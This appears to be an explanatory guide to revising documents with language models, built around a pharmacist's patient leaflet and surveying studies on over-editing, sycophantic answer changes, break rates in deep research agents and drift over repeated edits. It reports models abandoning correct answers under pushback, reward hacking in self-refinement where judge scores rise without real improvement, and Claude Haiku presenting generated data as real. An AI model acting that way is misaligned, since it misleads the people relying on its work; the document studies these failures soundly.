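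*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) reports that language models correcting grammar tend to go beyond the errors and make the text more fluent, although the usual tests penalise a wrong change more heavily than a missed error. Revisions to a patient leaflet should be judged the same way, because introducing a mistake does more harm than leaving an accurate sentence clumsy.

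### Giving up a correct statement

A model can also over-correct by following a reviewer who is wrong or unsure. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose the leaflet correctly says that new patients need blood tests twice a week, but a second reviewer misremembers the schedule and asks for "once a week". If the model makes that change, it will appear to have handled the comment correctly, and only a check against the hospital protocol would reveal the error.

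Merely expressing doubt can have the same effect. *Room to Reconsider* (November 2026) measured the harm and benefit of telling four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after they answered multiple-choice questions. The models could write either a short reply or one of up to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) before answering again. The table gives percentages, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

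| Model, questions and reply | Right at first | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge, short | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge, long | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge, long | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, school science, long | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 |

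With a repair rate of c (wrong answers corrected) and a break rate of k (right answers given up), a challenge raises accuracy only if the first accuracy is below

c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or about 76%. At those rates, questioning every statement in a leaflet that was already 90% right would spoil more statements than it corrected.

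Multiple-choice questions probably make doubt look more useful than it is. A model that abandons a wrong answer to a four-option question and picks another at random has a one-in-three chance of being right, whereas an open-ended answer, such as a dose, has no short list of alternatives. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), models told that they were wrong gave up 22% to 32% of their correct chemistry answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. At those rates, challenging every answer lowers a model's accuracy if it starts above 16% to 21%, and these models started at 28% to 41%. The loss was greatest in the version trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers without leading them to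 correct wrong ones.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found that wrong suggestions did more harm when they were well argued, and that every model was affected by them. A reviewer who uses one model to draft comments for another could cause the same problem by passing on a mistake that is convincingly written.

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), o3-mini almost never changed its answer after a challenge, and Llama 3.1 changed most often. With step-by-step reasoning, some models changed their answers less often on factual questions, but changes tended to become more common on matters of opinion. The measure counted every changed answer as sycophancy, including corrections of mistakes, so a low rate could also mean that a model keeps wrong answers when challenged.

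### Meeting the criteria without improving the work

Sometimes a draft scores better on everything the reviewer asked for without being any better for its readers. The early evidence comes from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. In the study, a model revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, while the same model, in a separate role as judge, commented on and marked them. Both roles had a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. People with a background in the humanities marked the essays against the same rubric, without seeing earlier drafts.

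With GPT-3.5, the model judge and the human markers gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both kept rising. When the same model marked each essay separately, without the revision history, its marks stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from taking part in the revision, not simply from using a model as the judge. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human marks improved in the later rounds.

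Both models are now old, and the people's marks varied with taste. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) suggests a milder version of the problem. In this test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were asked to improve 90 scientific abstracts, with either general instructions or a detailed rubric. The rubric improved scores for concise wording, sentence structure and making clear who does what. It did not significantly improve coherence, the way ideas connect across the abstract, although it covered that too. Coherence fell among the abstracts that started with high coherence scores.

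A program calculated these scores from features of the text, so they do not show whether readers liked the new abstracts less. But the result suggests that models act more readily on criteria they can satisfy one sentence at a time, such as "use short sentences" in the leaflet. A model could meet that criterion by splitting "Take the missed dose the same day, but skip it if you remember the next day" into short commands and losing the condition that connects them. The pharmacist should check whether a patient could follow the new advice, as well as whether the sentences are shorter.

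### When following comments more readily is a risk

Feedback Friction suggests models should accept comments more readily, while research on sycophancy suggests they should resist more often. Suppose experts write 100 comments, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A model that follows 90% of the right comments and 80% of the wrong ones makes 81 good changes and 8 bad ones. A more resistant model that follows 80% of the right comments and 30% of the wrong ones makes 72 good changes and 3 bad ones.

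The choice depends on how much harm a bad change does and whether anyone will notice it. The four-way check catches correct comments that the model ignored, because the requested change is missing, but it doesn't catch wrong comments that the model followed. For a patient leaflet, the more resistant model is probably safer if the pharmacist has time to repeat the comments it missed.

In some conditions, making a model less likely to give up right answers also makes it less likely to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* tried to reduce sycophancy by adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it answered without written reasoning. The strongest adjustment cut the share of right answers it gave up from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. This trade-off is easier to avoid when the model has room to reason. On school science questions,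 longer replies raised Qwen3-4B's correction rate from 21.3% to 49.6%, while the share of right answers it gave up stayed at 3.6%.

### Testing the remedies

One proposed remedy is to let the model dispute a comment and give its reasons, but an instruction alone may not be enough. When *Room to Reconsider* told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, too small a difference to count as an effect. The test covered only one small model, with short replies and no reference material. The pharmacist's prompt gives the model firmer grounds for an objection because it supplies the hospital protocol and asks the model to report any comment that contradicts it. None of these experiments tested such a prompt, so the pharmacist could try it with a deliberately wrong comment before relying on it.

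Limiting the scope of edits has better support, at least in code, but it can reduce how much a poor draft improves. Da Silva and colleagues asked their models to improve passages that human editors had changed, and the models often made wider changes than the people had. Explicitly limiting edits to a word, phrase or sentence reduced this overediting but did not eliminate it. With the limit, the poorest abstracts improved by an average of 4.6 percentage points less than with the rubric alone, while the best ones showed no significant difference. Tight limits may therefore suit a nearly finished leaflet better than a bad first draft, which may need a broad rewrite.

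The pharmacist can also ask for separate edits and approve them one by one. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to suggest self-contained edits to single sentences, so that a person can accept or reject each one. After several rounds, the edited arguments were almost as suitable for a discussion as fully rewritten ones. With such edits, the pharmacist could accept the sentence on St John's wort and reject the eight extra warnings.

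A second reviewer who has not seen the comments could catch both wasted effort and inflated scores. Pan and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer saw different amounts of the history. But such a reviewer can miss a repair, as the judge used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues often did with real feedback. On the planted errors, that judge chose the only repaired version 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, but 54.6% of the time when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them.

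It is therefore better to give two reviewers different jobs. The first has the annotations and both drafts, and sorts each comment into one of the four results. The second has only the new leaflet, the rubric and the hospital protocol, and marks the leaflet as if it were a first draft. The second reviewer hasn't seen the comment asking for "once a week", so has no reason to accept it on that basis and can check it against the schedule in the protocol.

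## Checking for damage outside the comments

A new draft can pass the four-way check on every comment and still be worse than the old one. Unless the model edits only marked passages, it writes the whole leaflet again, including the sentences that were already right. It may drop a fact, separate a claim from its source, undo a correction from an earlier round or change "may" to "will". The pharmacist has no comment to check these changes against, so has to look for them separately.

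### Research reports revised after one comment

Chen and colleagues built the Mr Dre benchmark to measure this kind of damage. They gave 266 research questions to five deep research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. The questions came from three sets, whose rubrics averaged between 13 and 26 requirements. GPT-4.1-mini gave each requirement 0 if the report missed it, 0.5 if the report covered it partly and 1 if the report covered it fully. The report's coverage score was the weighted average of these marks.

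GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the feedback. For a content comment, it took one requirement that the report had not fully met and phrased it as a user's request. For a format comment, it adapted one of 21 common requests that should not change the facts, such as adding a glossary. Two of the researchers read 100 of these comments and judged all of them natural and 98% concrete enough to act on.

The table compares draft 1 with draft 0, using averages over the three sets of questions. Rates are percentages, and changes in coverage are in percentage points.

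| Agent | Content comment: incorporation rate | Break rate | Change in coverage | Format comment: incorporation rate | Break rate | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6 | 29.7 | −5.9 | 98.5 | 14.8 | −3.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6 | 34.3 | −10.1 | 85.5 | 27.8 | −14.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0 | 38.6 | −8.5 | 91.1 | 23.9 | −6.4 |
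| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2 | 31.5 | −5.0 | 94.3 | 23.2 | −7.4 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | 23.5 | +0.3 | 94.9 | 14.0 | −2.1 |

The agents carried out more than 90% of the comments in nine of the ten cases, but coverage fell in nine of the ten. Break rates averaged 31% after content comments and 21% after format comments. In one case, a comment on a profile of the software company Palantir was only a request for more varied sentence lengths. Draft 1 had livelier prose but lacked a required paragraph.

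Citations also got worse. After a content comment, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 5 to 20 points in the four agents that cite sources. One report on the DeepSeek models went from 34 listed sources to 20 and lost the numbers that linked sources to sentences. When Chen and colleagues only asked Sonar to reflect on its reports and revise them, 68% of the revised reports had no citations.

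That open-ended request did less damage to the content, with an average break rate of 13%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a specific request prompts bolder editing, which extends to unrelated passages.

Some of these breaks could be marking errors, since the same requirement has to be marked twice. Two of the researchers checked 30 of them and agreed with about 96% of the marks. The agents' age is a bigger concern, since all five date from 2025. A more expensive OpenAI agent based on o3 still broke 19% of requirements after a content comment, but the team could afford to test it on only ten questions.

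### Gains and losses in a batch of comments

A high incorporation rate can hide a loss because the break rate applies to everything the draft already does well. Suppose the pharmacist sends k comments and the model carries out a share i of them. The draft already meets m requirements, and the revision breaks a share b of those. Then, on average,

gain ≈ k × i

loss ≤ m × b

Draft 0 of the leaflet meets 12 requirements (m). If the model follows nine comments in ten (i = 0.9) and damages a tenth of the good material (b = 0.1), a revision based on one comment gains 0.9 of a requirement and may lose 1.2, so it can make the leaflet worse. A revision based on five comments gains 4.5 for the same possible loss. The break-even number of comments is m × b / i, or 1.33 here, so two comments are enough for the gain to exceed the possible loss.

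The loss is an upper bound because some breaks are only partial. Draft 1 of the leaflet, for example, lost only half a point on Mr Dre's scale for listing two signs of bleeding instead of five. If every break were partial, the loss in the example would be 0.6, and the single comment would come out 0.3 ahead. Half marks can understate the harm, though, because the three missing signs may be the ones a patient has.

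The gain is approximate too, because acting on a comment about a half-met requirement can add only half a point, and some rounds also fix faults that nobody mentioned.

At Mr Dre's average rates after a content comment, one comment on the leaflet would gain about 0.9 and could lose as much as 3.7. Those rates are probably too pessimistic for two pages of text, since the agents in Mr Dre were rewriting reports of several thousand words and often searching the web again.

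The formula treats b as fixed, but in Mr Dre, sending several comments together lowered the break rate. It also raised coverage for all five agents.

### Edit plans and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the damage, using OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu on 75 of the questions. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the comment into a step-by-step edit plan, followed by an instruction to make no other changes. In the other, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, made the revision using a search tool.

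| Agent, after a content comment | Comment alone | Edit plan | Separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: break rate | 29.6 | 16.1 | 10.7 |
| OpenAI: change in coverage | −3.7 | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| DR Tulu: break rate | 25.6 | 14.1 | 9.5 |
| DR Tulu: change in coverage | +0.6 | +3.4 | +5.8 |

Both methods cut the break rate by about half or more, and OpenAI's revisions now improved reports instead of making them worse. The benefit was much smaller after format comments. The separate reviser also did more harm to citations. In OpenAI's reports, the share of cited claims that the source supported fell by 30 points with the reviser and by 22 points without it.

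The pharmacist's refinement prompt works like an edit plan because it lists each change and includes an instruction to copy the rest. In-place feedback restricts rewriting more firmly by keeping everything before the correction unchanged. But even in the best result here, about one requirement in ten was damaged, which is too many to skip the check.

### Fixes that disappear in later rounds

Chen and colleagues also ran three rounds with one new content comment in each. Tongyi and Sonar made little or no progress, and the other three agents improved slowly. To see how much the damage lowered coverage, the team calculated the coverage each agent would have reached by following every comment and damaging nothing. The latest drafts from OpenAI's agent fell 9 points short of that level, and Sonar's fell 26 points short.

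Some of the lost material had been written in response to earlier comments. After the first round, Sonar's reports satisfied 90% of the comments. After the third, they satisfied only 66% of all the comments made so far, although the earlier ones were still in the agent's context. A pharmacist who checks only the newest comments would miss these losses, so missed-dose advice corrected in round 1 needs checking again in rounds 2 and 3.

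### Feedback on the research process

The comments in Mr Dre each asked for particular content. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, tested comments on how the agent had done its research, for example that it had summarised policy without reading the laws themselves. They ran three models inside LangChain's agent on 50 tasks, with expert-written rubrics of about 40 requirements each. GPT-5.2 marked each report against the rubric. GPT-4.1 then used the marks to look for patterns in the requirements the report had met and missed, and wrote advice on two or three themes. The agent had to find the missing facts itself.

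| Model | Requirements met: draft 0 | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Break rate, round 1 | Break rate, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.9 | 59.9 | 60.9 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.6 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.9 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 13.4 | 9.0 |

The first round raised the weighted score by 8 to 15 points and repaired 35% to 40% of all unmet requirements. Sabharwal and colleagues call this percentage the incorporation rate, but it includes requirements that the advice did not address. It therefore corresponds to the repair rate and should not be compared with Mr Dre's 90%.

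The two studies used different tasks, models and graders, so neither shows which kind of comment is better. Much of the contrast may still be explained by how many requirements each kind could add. A single content comment could add one at most, whereas the broad advice applied to a report with 14 to 22 unmet requirements. GPT-4.1's revisions met a net 208 more requirements across the 50 reports, about four per report, even though they broke a sixth of those already met.

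In the second round, GPT-4.1 met 219 new requirements but no longer met 281 that it had met before. More requirements were already met when this round began, so there were fewer to gain and more that could be lost. The tasks on which it improved had averaged 44.7 after the first round, compared with 66.2 for those on which it got worse. Part of that difference is probably due to regression to the mean.

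Much of the damage comes from the agent's design, because it plans, searches and writes the whole report again in every round. Between drafts 1 and 2, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its cited web addresses and under 2% of its five-word sequences. DeepSeek kept 54% of the addresses and 27% of the sequences, and had by far the lowest break rate. The evidence from three models is only suggestive, but a report copied from the last draft would plausibly lose less than one written from scratch. DeepSeek's approach also used much more computing.

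In a GPT-4.1 task on the finances of the exchange operator CME Group, the feedback was to use quarterly filings. The new draft added some of the missing figures but replaced a correct net income with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from its list. A report on detecting deepfakes lost a statistic about harm to women even though its score rose from 50 to 79 points.

Self-revision introduced about as many problems as it fixed. When DeepSeek revised its first reports without outside feedback, the new versions met 199 additional requirements but no longer met 198 others.

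### Long sequences of edits that nobody checks

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied what happens when a user has a language model edit a document many times in a row without reading it in between. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents such as accounts, recipes, code and sheet music from 52 fields of work.

Every editing task comes with its reverse. A model might split a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, and then, in a new session, merge the files back into date order. A perfect model would return the original, so whatever differs is damage. The score after k edits is

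RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document and ŝ is the version that comes back after k/2 round trips. The function sim runs from 0 to 1 and compares content rather than wording. In a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter matches 200 g, but 800 g does not. The table gives scores as percentages for four of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
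| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. About 80% of the damage came from round trips that lost at least 10 points, and the round trips in between were nearly perfect. A clean result in rounds 1 and 2 is therefore a poor reason to skip the check in round 3.

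Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it. Alterations are harder to catch by reading, because a wrong dose doesn't leave a gap in the text the way a missing paragraph does.

Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents ten times as long. Laban and colleagues also gave four models basic tools for editing files and running code, but the tools did not help.

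The 25% figure does not describe revision with expert comments, because nobody corrected the documents between edits, so an early mistake could remain to the end, and because many of the tasks rearranged the whole document. Splitting, merging or categorizing material did more damage than local changes, so the leaflet needs a more thorough check after a comment asking for the urgent warnings to come first than after one correcting a phone number.

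Microsoft, where the three researchers work, made a similar point in May 2026. Its *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking and adds that commercial systems can reduce such losses by verifying their work. It also gives the loss for Python code as under 1%. Microsoft sells AI systems for office work, so it has reason to stress the limits of the result, but its description of the test is accurate.

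GPT 5.4, from March 2026, was among the newest models in the experiment, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4. A 25% loss is therefore probably too high an estimate for the best models of late 2026, but we won't know by how much until someone tests them.

### Drift in meaning and style

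Small unrequested changes can add up over rounds even when none looks like an error. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who paid a fine after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the second pass, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" £50,000. By the tenth, a bus had received the fine. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after an explosion.

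Translation through Thai, which the models handled less well than French, made this happen much faster. The models were also small and are now old, so the example exaggerates what a few rounds in English would do to a leaflet. It is still instructive that the qualifiers disappeared first. Tighter instructions and a lower temperature slowed the drift without stopping it. Plain rephrasing does not always cause such continued drift, either. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), which followed texts through 50 rephrasings, some texts kept changing while others settled into a short cycle of repeated versions.

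Style can shift in a single round. In the student essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, models asked for only minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed any such category by less than 5%. All three models pushed the essays towards formal, impersonal prose, so further rounds could well add to the shift. In the leaflet, "Call us if you notice any bleeding" might become "Prompt medical advice is essential in the event of significant bleeding". The new sentence would still meet a requirement to mention bleeding, but patients could take "significant" to mean that they can ignore a nosebleed.

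Length can drift too, as it did in Alexander's data-science experiment, where the papers grew over the rounds.

Asking another model whether the meaning has changed is not a safe check by itself. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly" to "exactly". Four AI judges then compared each altered passage with the original under three conditions. In the first, the rest of the passage was unchanged. In the second, a model had reworded the rest. In the third, the judges saw the reworded passage along with a short checklist. The table gives the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

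| Judge | Only the qualifier changed | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The altered sentence was identical in all three conditions, so the rewording around it made the change easier to miss. In one case, DeepSeek identified the change from "often" to "always" but labelled it minor and approved the passage. Under the checklist, the judges had to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and reject any change in certainty.

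The checklist may also make a judge too strict. GLM rejected about one in ten passages where only a heading had changed. Kaliutau did not test the checklist on good paraphrases, where false alarms would be more likely. For a leaflet, a few false alarms are acceptable, since the pharmacist can dismiss each one in seconds.

### Comparing the versions

When the new draft arrives, the pharmacist uses a word processor's comparison tool to check it against the saved old draft and tries to match each change to a comment. If a change matches no comment, the pharmacist restores the old wording unless there is a reason to keep the change, such as a correction that made the old sentence false. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a stricter version for scientific manuscripts, in which each edit can change only a set range of lines and replaces the old version only after passing automatic checks.

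If the comparison tool shows changes on nearly every line, the model has rewritten the leaflet, and reviewing the changes one by one is of little use. The pharmacist can reject the draft and repeat the request with tighter limits, or annotate the new leaflet as if it were draft 0.

The next step is to re-mark every requirement that any earlier draft met, including those from old comments. Each mark should come from reading the new leaflet rather than the model's list of changes, which is least likely to include accidental ones. It helps to record partial marks, because otherwise the fall from five signs of bleeding to two will look like no change.

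The pharmacist checks numbers and sources in a separate pass, comparing each dose, date and phone number with the hospital protocol and opening any cited source to confirm that it still supports the sentence beside it. The same pass includes small words such as "not", "only", "unless" and "up to". A model with Kaliutau's checklist can help here if it gets the old and new sentences side by side. The file's structure may also need checking, since agents tested on *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for editing documents in their original formats, repeatedly failed to preserve the documents' structure.

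A running record of the marks makes losses visible across rounds. Part of the leaflet's record might look like this.

| Requirement | Draft 0 | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take a double dose | Not met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Schedule of blood tests | Not met | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Storage instructions | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Five signs of bleeding | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
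| All 20 requirements, met in full | 12 | 15 | 18 | 17 |

In the third round, the pharmacist made only one comment, asking for the missing signs of bleeding, and the model put them back. But it also weakened the warning about double doses and lost the storage instructions for the second time, making draft 3 worse than draft 2. Because the pharmacist kept both drafts, repairing the leaflet doesn't require another round. Pasting the list of bleeding signs from draft 3 into draft 2 gives a leaflet that meets 19 of the 20 requirements, and that list is the only new text to check.

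## What each further round adds

In round 3, the model made the one correction the pharmacist asked for, but the leaflet got worse overall. Experiments that follow drafts through several rounds show that this is not unusual. The first round often brings the largest gain, and later revisions can do enough new damage to cancel much of the improvement. The measured gains from later rounds also depend on which draft the researchers score.

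### Reading a curve of scores

If sₜ is the score of draft t, the best score so far is

Bₜ = max(s₀, s₁, …, sₜ)

The leaflet's four drafts meet 12, 15, 18 and 17 requirements, so its best scores so far are 12, 15, 18 and 18. The drop from 18 to 17 shows that round 3 made the leaflet worse, but the best-so-far scores show only that it brought no improvement. Over a longer run, ten bad drafts in a row could appear only as a flat best-so-far curve.

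A best-so-far curve can also rise by chance, because few graders give the same draft the same mark every time. The highest of several marks usually overstates the draft's quality. If three marks for an unchanged draft typically span 4 points, the highest will be about 2 points above their average. A researcher who marks three drafts once each and keeps the best mark will tend to find a small gain even if the revisions didn't improve the draft.

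Many experiments end each run as soon as a draft passes. Later rounds cannot spoil a good draft, so the share of tasks passed cannot fall from one round to the next. Stopping at the first pass is realistic when a program checks the result, or when an expert, such as a pharmacist reviewing a leaflet, can tell that the draft is finished, but it is misleading when nobody can tell whether a draft is good enough.

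In one run by Javaji and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 spent 11 rounds on a mathematics problem whose correct answer was "14 or more". The only feedback was a repeated request to improve the solution. Drafts 2 to 5 gave the right answer, but draft 6 changed it to "15 or more" and every later draft kept the mistake. The run is therefore a success under a best-so-far score but a failure under a latest-draft score. A user who did not know the answer would have had no reason to stop at draft 5.

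The two measures can differ widely over a whole experiment. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B's last draft was right 40.5% of the time, but at least one draft was right for 46 of the 50 problems. The second figure seems to combine runs with five different prompts, so it overstates how many problems a single run would solve.

### Two rounds on data-science projects

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) scored the latest draft after every round, so the results include the rounds where the score fell. For a task from a university statistics course, a model had to choose a question, download real data, analyse it and write a short paper. A program then ran the project from scratch, and a second model marked it against a 26-item rubric, commenting on each item that fell short. The first model began each round in a fresh session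 with its own files, the record of the run, and the grader's marks and comments.

Seven models from five developers each served as both writer and grader, which made 49 pairs. Each pair completed three runs, for a total of 147. Alexander calls the first draft round one, so the study's "three rounds" are that draft (draft 0) and two rounds of revision.

The average score rose from 59% to 76%, gaining about 13 points in the first round and 5 in the second. In the first round, 105 runs improved, 24 stayed the same and 18 got worse. In the second, 77 improved, 34 stayed the same and 35 got worse. Thirty runs fell below their starting score at some point, and 16 finished below it.

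About a third of the gain came from projects that no longer scored zero. The rubric gave zero to any project that broke certain rules, such as the ban on invented data. The number of zeros fell from 24 to 8 and then to 5. Without those projects, the average rose from 70% to 80%.

The gain depended heavily on which model wrote the draft. Over the two rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3 points from a start of 92%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 46 from a start of 7%. In 15 of its 21 first drafts, Haiku had presented data it generated as real. A comment pointing this out could recover most of the marks at once, whereas Opus had not made this mistake.

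### Feedback or more time to work

Each round gave the writer another 30 minutes and 40 tool calls, such as running a script or reading a file. To separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of extra work, Alexander had the writers revise the same first drafts twice without any marks, comments or record of the run. In another test, each writer received the whole allowance of time and tool calls at the start and submitted a single project. The table gives average scores from the six models other than the writer.

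| Writer | Draft 0 | Two rounds without feedback | Two rounds with feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| All | 58 | 65 | 73 | 63 |

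Nearly half of the average gain came without feedback. DeepSeek gained 18 of its 23 points that way, but Haiku barely improved until a grader told it that its data were not real. Excluding Haiku, the final averages are 78% with feedback and 74% without.

In one long session, four of the seven writers came within three points of the final score they reached with feedback. Each writer had only three such sessions, so these figures are rough. Gemini and Haiku did much worse in the long sessions, and both stopped after using about half of their tool calls or less, whereas a new round at least makes a model start work again.

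All the writers had the complete rubric from the beginning, so the graders could point out requirements the writers had missed but had no new ones to add. A pharmacist whose standards are partly unwritten should have more to add in each round than these graders did.

### What the graders noticed

The graders were models rather than experts. In one of Alexander's checks, the same grader marked the same final project three times, and its scores spanned almost 4 points on average. In the first round, 45% of the changes were no larger than this spread, and in the second, 51%. Noise mostly cancels out over 147 runs, so the second round's average gain of 5 points is still meaningful, but a rise of 3 points on a single project is weak evidence of improvement.

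Alexander also took a good final project, planted one fault in each of seven copies, and had all seven models mark every copy three times. The unchanged project scored 95%. A copy that replaced downloaded earthquake data with random numbers scored 14%, because every grader except Haiku gave it zero. The other six faults barely lowered the score. The copy with the wrong main result in its headline and the copy with tests that checked nothing each scored 92%, and the copy that named the wrong data source scored 93%. A writer could therefore revise until a draft scored well and still publish the wrong finding.

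The graders were also harsher than human teaching assistants, with average marks 6 to 48 points lower on 56 real student projects. The graders and assistants agreed better on how the projects ranked, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.74. The increase from 59% to 76% is therefore better evidence that the projects improved by the graders' standards than of their final quality.

A grader that is too generous can end the improvement early. Gemini gave full marks to 51% of the projects it graded, which left the writers with little to act on. A project can also get worse after an almost perfect mark. In one run, Haiku gave one of Gemini's projects 99% and made one comment, on the discussion section. While rewriting that section, Gemini corrupted two formatting commands and used up its remaining tool calls trying to repair them. The score fell to 89%.

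### Eight rounds with exact feedback

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues avoided unreliable graders by having a program check every draft. A run stopped when no violations remained. The table gives the percentage of texts that had passed by each point. The length task required an exact number of words and certain words or phrases. The word task required particular words, sometimes in particular places. The sentence task set the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited sentence length.

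| Task and model | Draft 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Length, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Length, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 41.1 | 70.1 |
| Length, Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Words, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 51.3 | 56.0 | 60.4 | 70.4 | 82.3 |
| Words, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.8 | 50.2 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
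| Sentences, GLM-5.2 | 85.8 | 96.0 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

Most of the successes in DeepSeek's length runs came after round 2, and DeepSeek gained 29 points between rounds 4 and 8. On the word task, it gained only one point in those rounds, so a model's late progress on one kind of fault does not predict its progress on another. Sentence rules were the easiest to satisfy, and no model gained more than 4 points on them after round 4.

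A curve can flatten because there is little left to fix or because the model cannot fix what is left. To tell these apart, it helps to calculate the share of remaining failures that each round fixes:

hₜ = (Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁) / (1 − Sₜ₋₁)

where Sₜ is the share of texts that have passed by round t. On the length task, GPT-5.6 Sol's gains shrank from 31 points in round 2 to 12 in round 4, but the share of remaining failures it fixed rose from 45% to 75%. It was running out of failures. Qwen3 14B fixed only 3% of its failures in the first round, and under 2% of those left after round 4 in the next four rounds put together. It had about 84% of the texts still to fix and was getting almost nowhere.

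Runs that had failed after eight rounds seldom succeeded when given 24 more. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 selected failed runs from six of the smaller models to round 32. Twelve succeeded, ten of them runs of Llama 3.1 8B, and another 19 ran out of space in the model's context window.

Repeated drafts were an earlier sign that a run was likely to fail. Among length runs still unfinished after round 4, the odds of later success were about 95% lower at the highest level of repetition than with no repetition, after the researchers adjusted for the remaining error and other differences. This does not show that repetition caused the failures, since a model may repeat itself because it cannot produce a better draft.

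### Eleven rounds without an expert

Javaji and colleagues repeated one general prompt for 11 rounds, so the late rounds gave the model no new information. Their results for ideas, code and mathematics show the effect of asking for more revisions without giving new feedback.

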